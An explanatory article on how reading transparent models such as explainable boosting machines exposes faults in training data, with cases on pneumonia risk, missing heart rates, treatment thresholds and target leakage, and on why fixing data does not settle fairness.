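# Transparent models for finding and removing bias in training data, and what they cannot show in a fairness audit

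## Biased data, transparent models and measures of fairness

In machine learning, a transparent model is one that lets a person read directly from it how its named parts contribute to an output. The model learns its patterns from past records, so a person reading it may also find faults in those records, such as a missing value entered as a real one, an effect of hospital routine mistaken for biology, or an old prejudice recorded as a fact about job applicants. Developers have repaired data this way. Repairing the data doesn't establish that the system treats people fairly, because fairness depends on how decisions and errors affect different groups and on which differences people are willing to accept.

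### How a model learns from records

Most of the models discussed here are built from a table of data. Each row is a record, such as a loan applicant. Most columns hold features, such as income or the number of late payments, and one column holds the label, which is the outcome the model should predict, such as whether the applicant repaid. Training searches among functions of a chosen form for the function f that minimises the average of J(f(x), y), where x is a record's features, y is its label and J is the penalty when the prediction f(x) differs from y. Developers hold back part of the table as test data and use it to measure how well the finished model predicts.

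The table is this procedure's only source of information about the world. If loan officers recorded the wrong outcome for a certain kind of applicant, the best-fitting function repeats their mistake, and it still scores well on the test data, which contain the same mistake.

The phrase "biased data", which people tend to use for all such problems, covers faults that need quite different remedies. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. The other has a model that rates women as less suitable job candidates. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and more ratings from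 the same source carry the same prejudice.

### Five faults in data

Unrepresentative sampling omits or underrepresents some of the people or cases on which the model will be used. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures for training image classifiers, took about 45 per cent of them from the United States, 2.1 per cent from India and 1 per cent from China. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2017 test in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on pictures from countries such as Pakistan and India for categories like "bridegroom". Gaps in the training data can also result from the decisions being studied. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that a court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released that defendant. The data therefore has no outcomes for the people whom judges detained.

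Label bias is systematic error in the recorded outcomes that differs between groups. Random errors do less harm because, unlike systematic ones, they tend to average out with enough data. In hospital data, for example, developers often label a patient who had no laboratory test as if the result had been normal. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched Black and White emergency patients at two American teaching hospitals by age, sex, complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, doctors ordered blood cultures, which help to detect serious infections, for 10.3 per cent of the White patients and 9.5 per cent of the Black ones. A model trained on such labels could underestimate infection among Black patients. The gap was small, though, and doctors ordered troponin tests, which help to detect heart damage, more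 often for Black patients.

A badly chosen target can bias a model even when every entry in the training data is correct. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra medical help by predicting what their care would cost. Even accurate cost records could mislead, because less money was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, and removing the disparity would have raised their share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) classes this case as label bias, whereas *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) distinguishes errors in measuring the right thing from a mismatch between the thing measured and the thing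 wanted. The distinction is useful because better record-keeping can fix only the errors.

Measurement and coding errors mostly corrupt the features. Pulse oximeters, the clip-on devices that estimate oxygen in the blood, vary in accuracy across racial groups because of differences in skin. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) lists their readings among the errors that enter electronic health records and then models. Coding errors can occur when an intake form has no box for "unknown", which may leave a column full of zeros or 999s that are used in training as if they were real ages or incomes.

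The last fault is the spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data for a reason that does not hold when the model is used. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on 17,587 X-rays. The fracture model reached an AUC of 0.78 on an ordinary test set. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But the networks could also identify the scanner model from the images, with an AUC of 1.00. When the researchers built a test set in which patient traits and hospital routines were no longer correlated with fracture, the fracture model's AUC fell to 0.52. Dartmouth Health describes a later and more implausible case, in which models predicted from knee X-rays whether patients abstained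 from beer or refried beans.

One table can have several of these faults at once, and some do more damage than others. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) introduced known faults into the training portions of seven data sets and tested the resulting models on untouched portions. Their main measure was the gap between two groups in how often the model gave a favourable rating to people whose true outcome was favourable. Removing 80 per cent of the disadvantaged group from training barely changed that gap on most of the data. By contrast, flipping 20 per cent of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones raised the gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21 on a standard income data set, as much as removing every woman from training did.

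The models in that experiment never received sex as an input. Sex is a protected attribute, meaning that law or morality restricts unequal treatment based on it, but other columns can serve as proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about a protected attribute. A separate classifier could guess a person's sex from the remaining columns of the income data with an AUC of 0.93. On the two data sets with the weakest proxies, where the same exercise gave about 0.7 or less for ethnicity, flipped labels produced no statistically significant change in the gap. The experiment's findings are limited because its "untouched" test records were sampled from the original data and kept any faults it already had.

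### Statistical bias and unfairness

Mitchell and colleagues use "statistical bias" for a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, caused by skewed sampling or measurement error. They distinguish it from societal bias, meaning objectionable social arrangements that appear even in accurate data. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, women made up 5 per cent of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies in 2018. An image search for "CEO" that returned five women in every hundred pictures would have been statistically accurate, but one could still object to it. Conversely, a scale that reads one kilogram heavy for everybody is statistically biased but need not discriminate against anyone.

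Researchers mix these senses freely. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, sorted 6,520 articles by topic and found meanings that ranged from a social and ethical problem to a statistical parameter that engineers tune on purpose. Identifying bias even in the narrow, technical sense requires information from outside the dataset. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* argues that nobody can establish label bias from data alone, because a label is wrong only relative to the quantity someone meant to record. Likewise, a transparent model displays the relation it has learned, but the reader has to know enough about hospitals or loans to suspect that the relation is false.

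### Transparent models and post hoc explanations

Some transparent models are points tables, in which a clerk adds up a few whole numbers, and others are short lists of if-then rules. An additive model gives each feature, or pair of features, its own function and sums the results, so a reader can see from the curve for age where it raises the score. These models can be surprisingly accurate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents a three-rule model that predicts rearrest from age and the number of past crimes. It was as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score then widely used in American courts, which draws on more than 130 factors.

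An opaque model is one that people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Developers often account for such a model's output with a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. The method may fit a simple model that imitates the opaque one, or highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result. Rudin objects that an explanation that matched the opaque model everywhere would itself be a usable transparent model, so nobody would need the original. If the opaque model is still needed, its explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users cannot tell which ones.

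In Rudin's best example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and has no access to race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so an imitation model could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That rule would be a false account of what the original model computes. She thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016, when it fitted a simple formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her argument is weaker against explanations that make narrower claims. A method that reports only whether the output changes when one input changes can be exactly right about that without describing the rest of the model.

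A model's type does not guarantee that it is transparent. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three things a person might understand about a model: the whole of it at once, each part separately, or the training procedure. A formula with thousands of terms is too large to understand as a whole, and Lipton argues that a compact neural network may be easier to take in than a very deep decision tree. Parts that are easy to read can also mislead. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) measures interpretability by how well a given person can understand the decision process from the model alone, so the same formula may be clear to an actuary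 and opaque to the applicant.

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, define transparency as a relation between a system and somebody's questions. A job candidate asks why the employer turned her down, a recruiter asks how the software arrived at its scores, and an auditor asks whether all candidates receive equal treatment. The system is transparent to each of them to the extent that its structure contains the answer, and it may contain one answer but lack another. They deliberately leave out whether the person would understand the answer, which seems a large omission, but the core of the definition is useful for examining faults in data. A points table shows how much a late payment lowers an applicant's score, but not whether the bank recorded that payment correctly or who never applied.

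### Measures of fairness on an invented example

A fairness audit examines whether a system treats groups or individuals acceptably, by criteria the auditors state. Many of these criteria are simple proportions. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims for investigation, and its claimants fall into two groups of 100. Some claimants were overpaid, and a perfect model would flag all of them and no one else.

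| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Received too much, flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Received too much, not flagged | 10 | 5 |
| Received the right amount, flagged | 10 | 5 |
| Received the right amount, not flagged | 50 | 75 |
| Selection rate | 40/100 = 40% | 20/100 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 10/60 = 16.7% | 5/80 = 6.25% |
| False discovery rate | 10/40 = 25% | 5/20 = 25% |
| Accuracy | 80/100 = 80% | 90/100 = 90% |

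The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share that the model flags among people it should not flag. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people whom the model should not have flagged. The last two are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, here ten people from group A, and differ only in the denominator. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Over all 200 people it is 170/200, or 85 per cent. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for the group where it is lowest, here 80 per cent for group A.

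The table supports different conclusions about fairness, depending on the measure used. An official who uses the false discovery rate will find nothing wrong, because in both groups one in four investigations is of somebody who received the right amount. A claimant in group A who received the right amount can object that her chance of being investigated is one in six, when in group B it would be one in sixteen.

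In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that among defendants with a higher-risk rating, roughly the same proportion were later rearrested, regardless of race. Mitchell and colleagues review proofs that an imperfect model cannot in general meet both standards of fairness when the groups' underlying rates differ, as they do in the invented table.

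All the figures except the selection rate also depend on the labels. Suppose that ten of the thirty overpaid claimants whom the model flagged in group A had in fact received the right amount, and that past investigators recorded them wrongly. The false discovery rate for group A is then 20/40, or 50 per cent, and no longer matches the rate for the other group. The false positive rate becomes 20/70, about 28.6 per cent, and accuracy drops to 70 per cent. The model's decisions are the same, and an auditor who trusted the office's records would have missed all these differences. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work on fairness in their field, which trains models to outline tumours and other objects in images, treated the human outlines as correct and blamed every disparity on the model.

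Knowing the office's formula is not enough to fill in even one cell of the table, because the cells come from applying the formula to particular people and finding out what was true of them.

### From reading a model to repairing its data

The hope is that reading a transparent model leads to better data and then to a better system. This takes five steps. Suppose the benefits office uses an additive model. An analyst reads its curves and sees that a household size of zero adds heavily to the score. She recognizes this as an anomaly because a claimant is at least one person. She then finds the source. One branch left the field blank, the import software wrote zeros, and that branch happened to investigate far more claims than the others. She corrects the data by marking the zeros as missing, and retrains the model. Finally, she checks the result by recomputing the rates for both groups from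 labels she has reason to trust.

The steps can fail independently. The zero was easy to notice because it was absurd, but a curve that matched the analyst's own prejudice would look like confirmation. Finding the source requires investigation outside the model, because the model contains the learned relation but no record of how it arose. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) distinguish why a model gave a certain output from why it developed the behaviour. Training-data attribution addresses the second question by estimating how much each training record contributed to a behaviour, but they warn that the answer depends on what is held fixed. Estimating what would happen after retraining on a different selection of records is different from estimating how each record affected this particular model in this particular training run.

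Correction and checking get less attention than they should. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an insight into a neural network, an action taken because of it, and evidence that the action helped. The same distinction applies to transparent models. Much published work stops at the insight. For the benefits office, that would mean a report about the zeros but no new figures for groups A and B.

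### What different kinds of study can show

Case reports in which someone read a model of real data and found a fault show that this can happen. Rudin recalls a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, which used accounting records going back to the 1890s. The choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements and exposed false assumptions about how the data arose. No second team worked on the same records without interpretable models, so we cannot separate the models' contribution from that of careful people looking hard at messy data. Case reports also leave out the faults that people reading the models missed.

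Controlled experiments avoid this problem by planting the fault. Parikh and colleagues shrank the outlines on a chosen proportion of women's faces, so they knew where every planted error was and could test a detection method against them. They also ran their method on real photographs of skin lesions, each with one human outline. There they concede that differences between lighter and darker skin may come from wrong outlines or from something else that differs. Planted faults are usually cleaner than natural ones, however, and Orgad and colleagues caution that insights from simplified set-ups may not transfer to realistic ones.

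Unlike an experiment, a proof covers every model and data set that meets its assumptions, including those not yet built. It does not show how often those assumptions hold. A proof can also show that a result is not guaranteed, such as matching error rates from matching formulas, without showing that failures are common.

Observing a deployed system shows what happened to real people, but its usual weakness is that the true outcomes are missing. Chang and colleagues could count who received a test, but they could not work out how far a model's errors would differ by race, because nobody knows the diagnoses of the untested. Obermeyer and colleagues got further because they could compare the costs that the algorithm predicted with signs of uncontrolled illness. Even then, evidence that a system harmed one group does not show that a readable version would have led anyone to catch the harm sooner.

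Legal documents show what providers are required to do. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, though Ceccon and colleagues complain that it does not specify how. A statute can set the claim that a provider has to support, perhaps through an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to its evidence. The other kinds of study have to establish whether the provider examined the data and whether the examination worked.

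## Case reports: faults in real data found by reading a model

Most of the well-documented cases in which somebody read a model and found a fault in real data come from medicine and involve additive models, which statisticians introduced in the 1980s. An additive model has the form

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

Here x1 to xn are the features of one record and E[y] is the expected outcome. If the outcome is yes or no, such as death in hospital, E[y] is its probability p. The link function g converts p to a scale on which contributions add up, usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The number b0 is a baseline. Each f is a shape function, a curve that gives the amount to add for each value of one feature. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

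In the pneumonia data discussed below, 10.86 per cent of patients died, so the odds of death were about 0.122. If a term adds 0.22 to the log odds of death for a patient at that average risk, it multiplies her odds by e^0.22, or about 1.25, and raises her chance of dying to 13.2 per cent.

### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Amsterdam later tried on welfare applications, is an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) released the standard software. Training starts with every curve flat. The algorithm takes one feature, fits a small tree to the model's remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It then recalculates the errors and moves to the next feature, returning to the first after the last. For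 the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds through the features, with each tree contributing a hundredth of its output.

Because the steps are so small, the order of the features hardly matters, and two correlated features tend to share an effect. Each tree splits only one feature, so the trees for that feature add up to a staircase, which the software stores as a lookup table. To make a prediction, it looks up one number per feature, adds them to the baseline and converts the sum to a probability. The software also trains several such models on different subsamples and averages their curves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) explains that this averaging makes the result more stable. The spread among the separate curves gives a rough error bar.

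On a plot of a shape function, the horizontal axis shows the feature's values and the vertical axis shows what each value adds to the score. The software shifts every curve so that its average over the training records is zero. A height of zero therefore means an average contribution, not necessarily a healthy value. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) includes such curves for pneumonia patients. The age curve rises from about −0.25 below age 50 to about 0.35 from age 85.

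Some effects depend on two features together. The model can include these as pairwise terms, f(xi, xj), each shown as a heat map with one feature on each axis and colour for the amount added. The algorithm first fits the single-feature curves, then ranks all pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors. The pneumonia data had 46 features and 1,035 possible pairs, of which the final model kept ten. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, an opaque model that averages many large trees. Reading the whole model means studying 56 plots, and the effect of age is spread over its own curve and at least two heat maps.

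### The heart rates that nobody recorded

The pneumonia data describe 14,199 patients treated in American hospitals in the late 1980s. The aim was to predict which patients might die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, trained an EBM on these records and examined its curve for heart rate. As expected, the risk was high for very slow heart rates (10 to 30 beats a minute) and for fast ones (125 to 200). Between 38 and 125, however, the curve was flat at +0.22. Almost all healthy adults have heart rates in that range, so the model was adding to the predicted risk of patients whose heart rate was normal.

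The cause was in the raw data, where no patient had a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125. The rate was missing for 91 per cent of patients, and the data set gave it as zero. Clinicians had apparently left out normal heart rates. Patients with normal heart rates were therefore all plotted at zero, where the curve had its lowest value, −0.04. The trees had no data between 38 and 125, so they interpolated between the very sick patients on either side. Chen and colleagues expect most other models, including neural networks, to do something similar.

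The model would work well as long as every hospital kept leaving normal rates blank. If one hospital started recording them all, a patient with a rate of 80 would get +0.22 instead of −0.04, making her predicted odds of dying about 30 per cent higher than those of an identical patient with no recorded rate. Ordinary test data cannot reveal this error because, like the training data, they contain no patients with a recorded normal rate.

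Caruana and colleagues had already noticed the gap in 2015, also from an additive model. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier users of the data had missed it. In 2023 the researchers added a repair by redrawing the curve between 38 and 125 as a flat line at about the level it had at zero. They assumed that the missing rates were spread evenly over that range, so the result should be close to that of filling the gaps with random rates from the range and retraining.

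This edit changes only the model. The table still contains zeros for 91 per cent of patients, so any other model trained on it will have the same fault. Correcting the data would require finding the true heart rates, which Chen and colleagues consider the best solution but often an impossible one. The edit also assumes that a missing rate was a normal rate, but some patients may have had no reading for other reasons. Nobody can check the edit against the existing records, because no patient falls in the redrawn range and all 14,199 patients get the same scores as before.

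### Testing why values are missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing values. Values are missing completely at random if every record has the same chance of a gap. They are, confusingly, called "missing at random" if the chance depends only on other recorded features, as when doctors skip a test for young patients. They are missing not at random if the chance depends on something unrecorded, including the missing value itself, as it did with the heart rates. Deleting incomplete records is reasonably safe only if the values are missing completely at random and few records are incomplete.

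Chen and colleagues devised a test for whether values are missing completely at random. They give missing values a code outside the real range, such as −5 for bilirubin, and fit an EBM, whose curve then has a separate step for the missing group. Because the software centres each curve on zero, the height of that step, θ, should be close to zero if the values are missing completely at random. The test divides θ by its standard error and rejects randomness if the ratio differs significantly from zero (p < 0.05).

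To try out their test, they deleted some of the ages from records in MIMIC-II, a collection of intensive-care data from a Boston hospital. In 200 data sets they chose which ages to delete completely at random, and in another 200 they chose them using a formula based on the other features. The table shows how often their test and Little's test, a standard method from 1988, rejected complete randomness.

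| Share of ages deleted | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely random gaps, Little's test | 3.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Completely random gaps, EBM test | 8.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Gaps that depend on other features, Little's test | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaps that depend on other features, EBM test | 91.0% | 88.5% | 89.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their EBM test is more reliable than Little's test for completely random gaps when many values are missing. That conclusion seems too favourable. A test with a threshold of 0.05 should raise a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time, and Little's test roughly does. The EBM test missed about a tenth of the non-random gaps. It can also miss such a gap if the patients with missing values happen to have average risk. Its advantage is that the plot shows whether these patients do better or worse than average, and by how much.

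They also trained EBMs to predict which values were missing. One EBM predicted missing sodium readings with an AUC of about 0.98. Its curves showed that patients with a bilirubin reading were much less likely to lack a sodium reading, which makes sense because laboratories measure bilirubin as part of a panel that includes sodium. Another curve showed that urea readings were more often missing at body temperatures from 36 to 37.5 degrees. Doctors may order fewer blood tests for patients without a fever.

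### Filled gaps and faults that editing cannot repair

Developers often fill gaps in data with estimates, which is called imputation. In MIMIC-II, 60 per cent of patients had no P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs get oxygen into the blood. A ratio near 1,000 is healthy and a low one is dangerous. Doctors tend to skip the measurement when a patient looks well supplied with oxygen. Chen and colleagues examined a version of the data in which the gaps had been filled with the average measured value, 323.6. The EBM's curve showed a sudden drop in risk at 323.6, because imputation had given that value to a large group of mostly healthy patients. The model would therefore rate a patient whose real ratio is 323 as low-risk, even though her lungs are impaired.

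Editing the curve cannot fix this. Healthy patients whose missing value was filled in as 323 and sick patients with a measured 323 share the same point on the curve, so any height there will be wrong for one of the groups. Somebody has to give the missing values their own code in the data table.

More sophisticated imputation did not help. MissForest predicts each missing value from the patient's other features with a random forest, and nearest-neighbour imputation uses the average of similar patients. Both filled the gaps with ratios well below 1,000, although the true ones were probably close to it. This is probably because both methods learn from the patients whom doctors chose to measure, who were sicker. The estimates lowered the predicted risk for patients with ratios between 0 and 800, so Chen and colleagues think these methods could do more harm than the simple average. The damage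 is also harder to see than a spike at the average, because a curve that is somewhat too low over most of its length looks normal unless one compares it with curves from other versions of the data.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known case predates the EBM and comes from a mid-1990s research project that trained several kinds of model on pneumonia records. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate program that learned readable rules produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could send asthmatics home without the care that had kept their death rate low. The team could have corrected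 the neural network for asthma, but decided not to use it because they did not know what else it had learned.

Two decades later, the additive model showed the asthma effect again, along with similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds heart disease to the list. Caruana believes the old neural network had also learned the effects of chest pain and heart disease, and that nobody knew because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them. The rule-based model was readable, but it revealed only one of these faults, and the others stayed hidden for about twenty years.

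The asthma records were accurate, unlike the heart rates, but the label was wrong for admission decisions. It recorded whether patients died given the care they received, whereas an admission decision depends on what would happen without that care. Caruana points out that the same model would suit an insurer who wants to estimate future costs. He also warns that deleting the asthma column would not solve the problem. He prefers to keep such columns and edit the model, either by removing the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the score.

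How far asthma should raise the score is harder to decide. Presumably few asthmatics in the data went without intensive treatment, so the number has to come from medical judgement. The explanation for the pattern is also a medical judgement. In Caruana's account, the doctors thought that asthmatics "probably" went straight into hospital and probably also sought help sooner. Their explanation is convincing, but the curve would look the same if it were wrong.

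### Round-number thresholds in intensive care

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, made this kind of reading systematic. They reasoned that if doctors start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number, the risk of death may drop abruptly at that number. They fitted EBMs to the pneumonia data and to three successive MIMIC collections, which together span three decades at one hospital and contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. They then tested every curve for jumps and peaks.

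The test for a jump compares the fitted curve f with a version f* in which a straight ramp replaces the step. The statistic is the difference in log-likelihood,

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f*)

where X stands for the patients' features and Y for their outcomes. A large positive value means that the step makes the observed deaths and survivals more probable than the ramp does. To find peaks, the method looks for places where the slope of the curve changes from rising to falling. It ignores dips, because a dip in the middle of a curve usually marks the healthy range. The researchers repeated the fitting on 100 resampled versions of the data to get confidence intervals.

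In the pneumonia data, after adjustment for the other recorded features, the odds of dying were more than 30 per cent lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20 per cent lower for those with asthma and 18 per cent for those with chronic lung disease. Lengerich and colleagues report that these effects did not depend on the type of model.

The intensive-care data contained similar reversals. Very high blood sodium is dangerous, yet in all three collections patients above 155 units had a lower risk than patients at 145. Treatment with water and electrolytes became more common above 150. High creatinine is a sign of failing kidneys, but in the newest collection risk was highest at moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that range. Continuous dialysis became much more common at 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients with moderate levels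 might benefit from treatment doctors now reserve for severe cases.

The jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 in the older data had smoothed out in later data, but one at 80 remained. In the pneumonia data, a jump in risk linked to blood urea nitrogen was sharper for men than for women, which the researchers take as a sign that doctors applied the threshold more strictly to men.

This evidence is stronger than in the asthma case because the treatment records show that care did change near some of the thresholds. They do not establish that the change in care caused the change in deaths. Some patients with very high creatinine may have had kidney failure for years and been stable on dialysis, in which case giving dialysis to others would not bring them the same low risk. Lengerich and colleagues ask for prospective studies and note that some apparent jumps may come from ranges with few patients.

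### A gait data set with a left-right confound

Reading a model can also expose a fault in the data when the model is mostly opaque. In *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis*, Sadeghsalehi (2025) trained neural networks to recognise illnesses from the way people walk. Participants wore motion sensors on the head, the lower back and each foot. A separate branch of the network processed the data from each sensor, and an attention layer gave the four branches weights that added up to 100 per cent. A reader can see these weights but not what happens inside the branches.

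The network put 71.0 per cent of the weight on the right foot and 0.1 per cent on the left when telling patients with hip osteoarthritis from healthy people. For stroke patients, the figures were 77.4 and 0.0 per cent. This was suspicious because one would expect a test for uneven walking to compare both feet. Sadeghsalehi checked the published description of the data and found that all 15 patients with osteoarthritis in one hip had it on the right. A network trained on these patients could miss osteoarthritis in the left hip.

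The stroke finding is less secure. The study gives the affected side as 47 right, 2 left and 0 "ambidextrous". That last term describes handedness, so these figures may well record which hand the patients preferred. They also add up to 49, although the study counts 47 stroke patients. The test sets were tiny, with two osteoarthritis patients and eight stroke patients, and the confidence intervals describe variation among test samples rather than among retrained networks. Another network, trained to distinguish Parkinson's disease from stroke, gave the right foot only 1.5 per cent of the weight. Sadeghsalehi suggests that it had recognised the right foot as a confounder, but training rewards a network for using any cue that works, including a confounder.

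### Target leakage in heart screening

Target leakage occurs when a feature is a consequence of the outcome the model should predict. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues looked for it in a large American telephone survey that many researchers use to build screening models for heart disease (*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, 2026). Published models tend to reach an AUC of about 0.89. They trained ten kinds of model, including an EBM, on 442,067 respondents to predict who had ever had a heart attack, and all ten had AUCs between 0.8905 and 0.8933.

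Then they removed two of the 39 features: an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest scan. Both often result from investigating a heart attack. All ten models lost between 0.049 and 0.051 and ended up between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The EBM's score fell from 0.8927 to 0.8430. Because such different models lost nearly the same amount, the extra accuracy must have come from the two features. How much of it counts as leakage depends partly on the definition, since angina can also come before a heart attack and the survey does not record which came first.

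The team found this leak by considering when in a patient's life each piece of information arises, not by reading a model. They sorted the features by risk of leakage on that basis before they fitted anything. A curve showing that angina raises the score would not have alerted cardiologists to the leak, because they would expect that relationship.

They did use the EBM's readable structure to reduce a gap in detection between women and men. At the chosen screening threshold, the model detected 75.4 per cent of the women who had had a heart attack and 89.0 per cent of the men. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five training runs. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, because other features served as proxies for sex. Adding a separate baseline for each sex reduced it to 1.0 point. Setting a different threshold for each sex worked about as well, reducing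 it to 1.3 points, and can also be done with an opaque model.

The team reports that the repair narrowed the gap in false positive rates from 0.141 to 0.007 but widened the gap in false discovery rates from 0.038 to 0.070. Anyone can inspect such an edit, but whoever makes it still has to choose between measures of fairness.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about race

All these cases depend on the plotted curve reflecting the data. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* by fitting additive models to the same ten data sets with several algorithms. The four best algorithms had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of one another, but their curves could be very different.

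One data set covered 6,172 defendants from the Florida county at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. An additive model built from splines (smooth curves) showed a strong effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending, while a variant of the EBM showed almost none. Their AUCs were 74.3 and 74.5 per cent, too close to justify preferring either model. An auditor would report racial bias in the data if they had only the first model, but would probably report none if they had only the second.

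The only difference between the two models is that the standard EBM cycles through all the features, while the variant picks at each step the feature that reduces the error most. The variant is therefore sparse, relying on a few strong features and largely ignoring the rest. Race is correlated with stronger features, which can absorb its effect, and both models fit the data about equally well. The standard EBM showed a much larger effect of race. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend it for finding bias, although they accept that there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the causal truth.

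This result is awkward because sparse models are popular for being short and easy to read. It also affects how to interpret attempts to make an EBM fairer. Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned an EBM on income data with a penalty for unequal rates of favourable predictions, and sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth. They take this as proof that the model relied less on sex. But one of the settings they tuned controls how greedily training picks features, and greedier training can shrink the sex term while proxies for sex keep its effect.

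Chang and colleagues also measured which people's outcomes a model predicts less well when it is sparse. They used cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model more heavily the more confidently it predicts the wrong outcome. The table shows how the loss on the Florida data changed relative to the standard EBM.

| Group | People | Sparse variant | Standard EBM without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 6,172 | +0.49% | +0.10% |
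| Black | 3,175 | +0.72% | +0.06% |
| White | 2,103 | −0.02% | −0.01% |
| Other | 343 | +1.45% | +0.31% |
| Asian | 31 | +6.48% | +6.08% |
| Native American | 11 | −2.26% | +1.39% |

They conclude that sparse models can be unfair to small groups. The two most striking rows are weak evidence for this, however, because each test portion held only 15 per cent of the records, or about five Asian and two Native American defendants, and the researchers averaged over only five splits. For Native Americans the sparse variant did better. The income data cover 32,561 people and give firmer support. The sparse variant's loss was 5.17 per cent higher for White people, 7.13 per cent higher for 311 American Indian and Eskimo people, and 19.05 per cent higher for 271 people in the category "Other". But it was also 5.27 per cent higher overall, so the two models were not equally good on this measure.

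The choice of algorithm also determines which faults are visible. On the intensive-care data, the EBM showed the sharp drop at the average P/F ratio, while the spline model smoothed it away and distorted the curve for ratios from 300 to 600. The EBM's risk curve for the real data also dipped near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attributed to treatment thresholds. But when they created artificial outcomes for the same patients from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The algorithm can therefore produce at least part of what looked like an effect of medical practice, so the round-number findings also call for caution.

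### What the published cases leave out

Researchers who read 56 plots and find nothing odd seldom write a paper about it. A hospital therefore cannot use the published cases to estimate how likely it is to find a fault in its own data, or how many hours of reading that would take. The cases also provide little evidence about false alarms. An analyst who sees a strange bump in a plot can usually think of a reason for it, and a doctor can think of a more plausible one. If the reason is wrong, the resulting edit adds a new error to the model with an expert's approval.

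The evidence is also narrower than you would expect from the number of papers. Rich Caruana co-wrote the studies on asthma, missing heart rates, round-number thresholds and disagreeing additive models, and all four use the same pneumonia records. Three also use MIMIC-II. Other groups may have had the same success with other data, or tried and given up.

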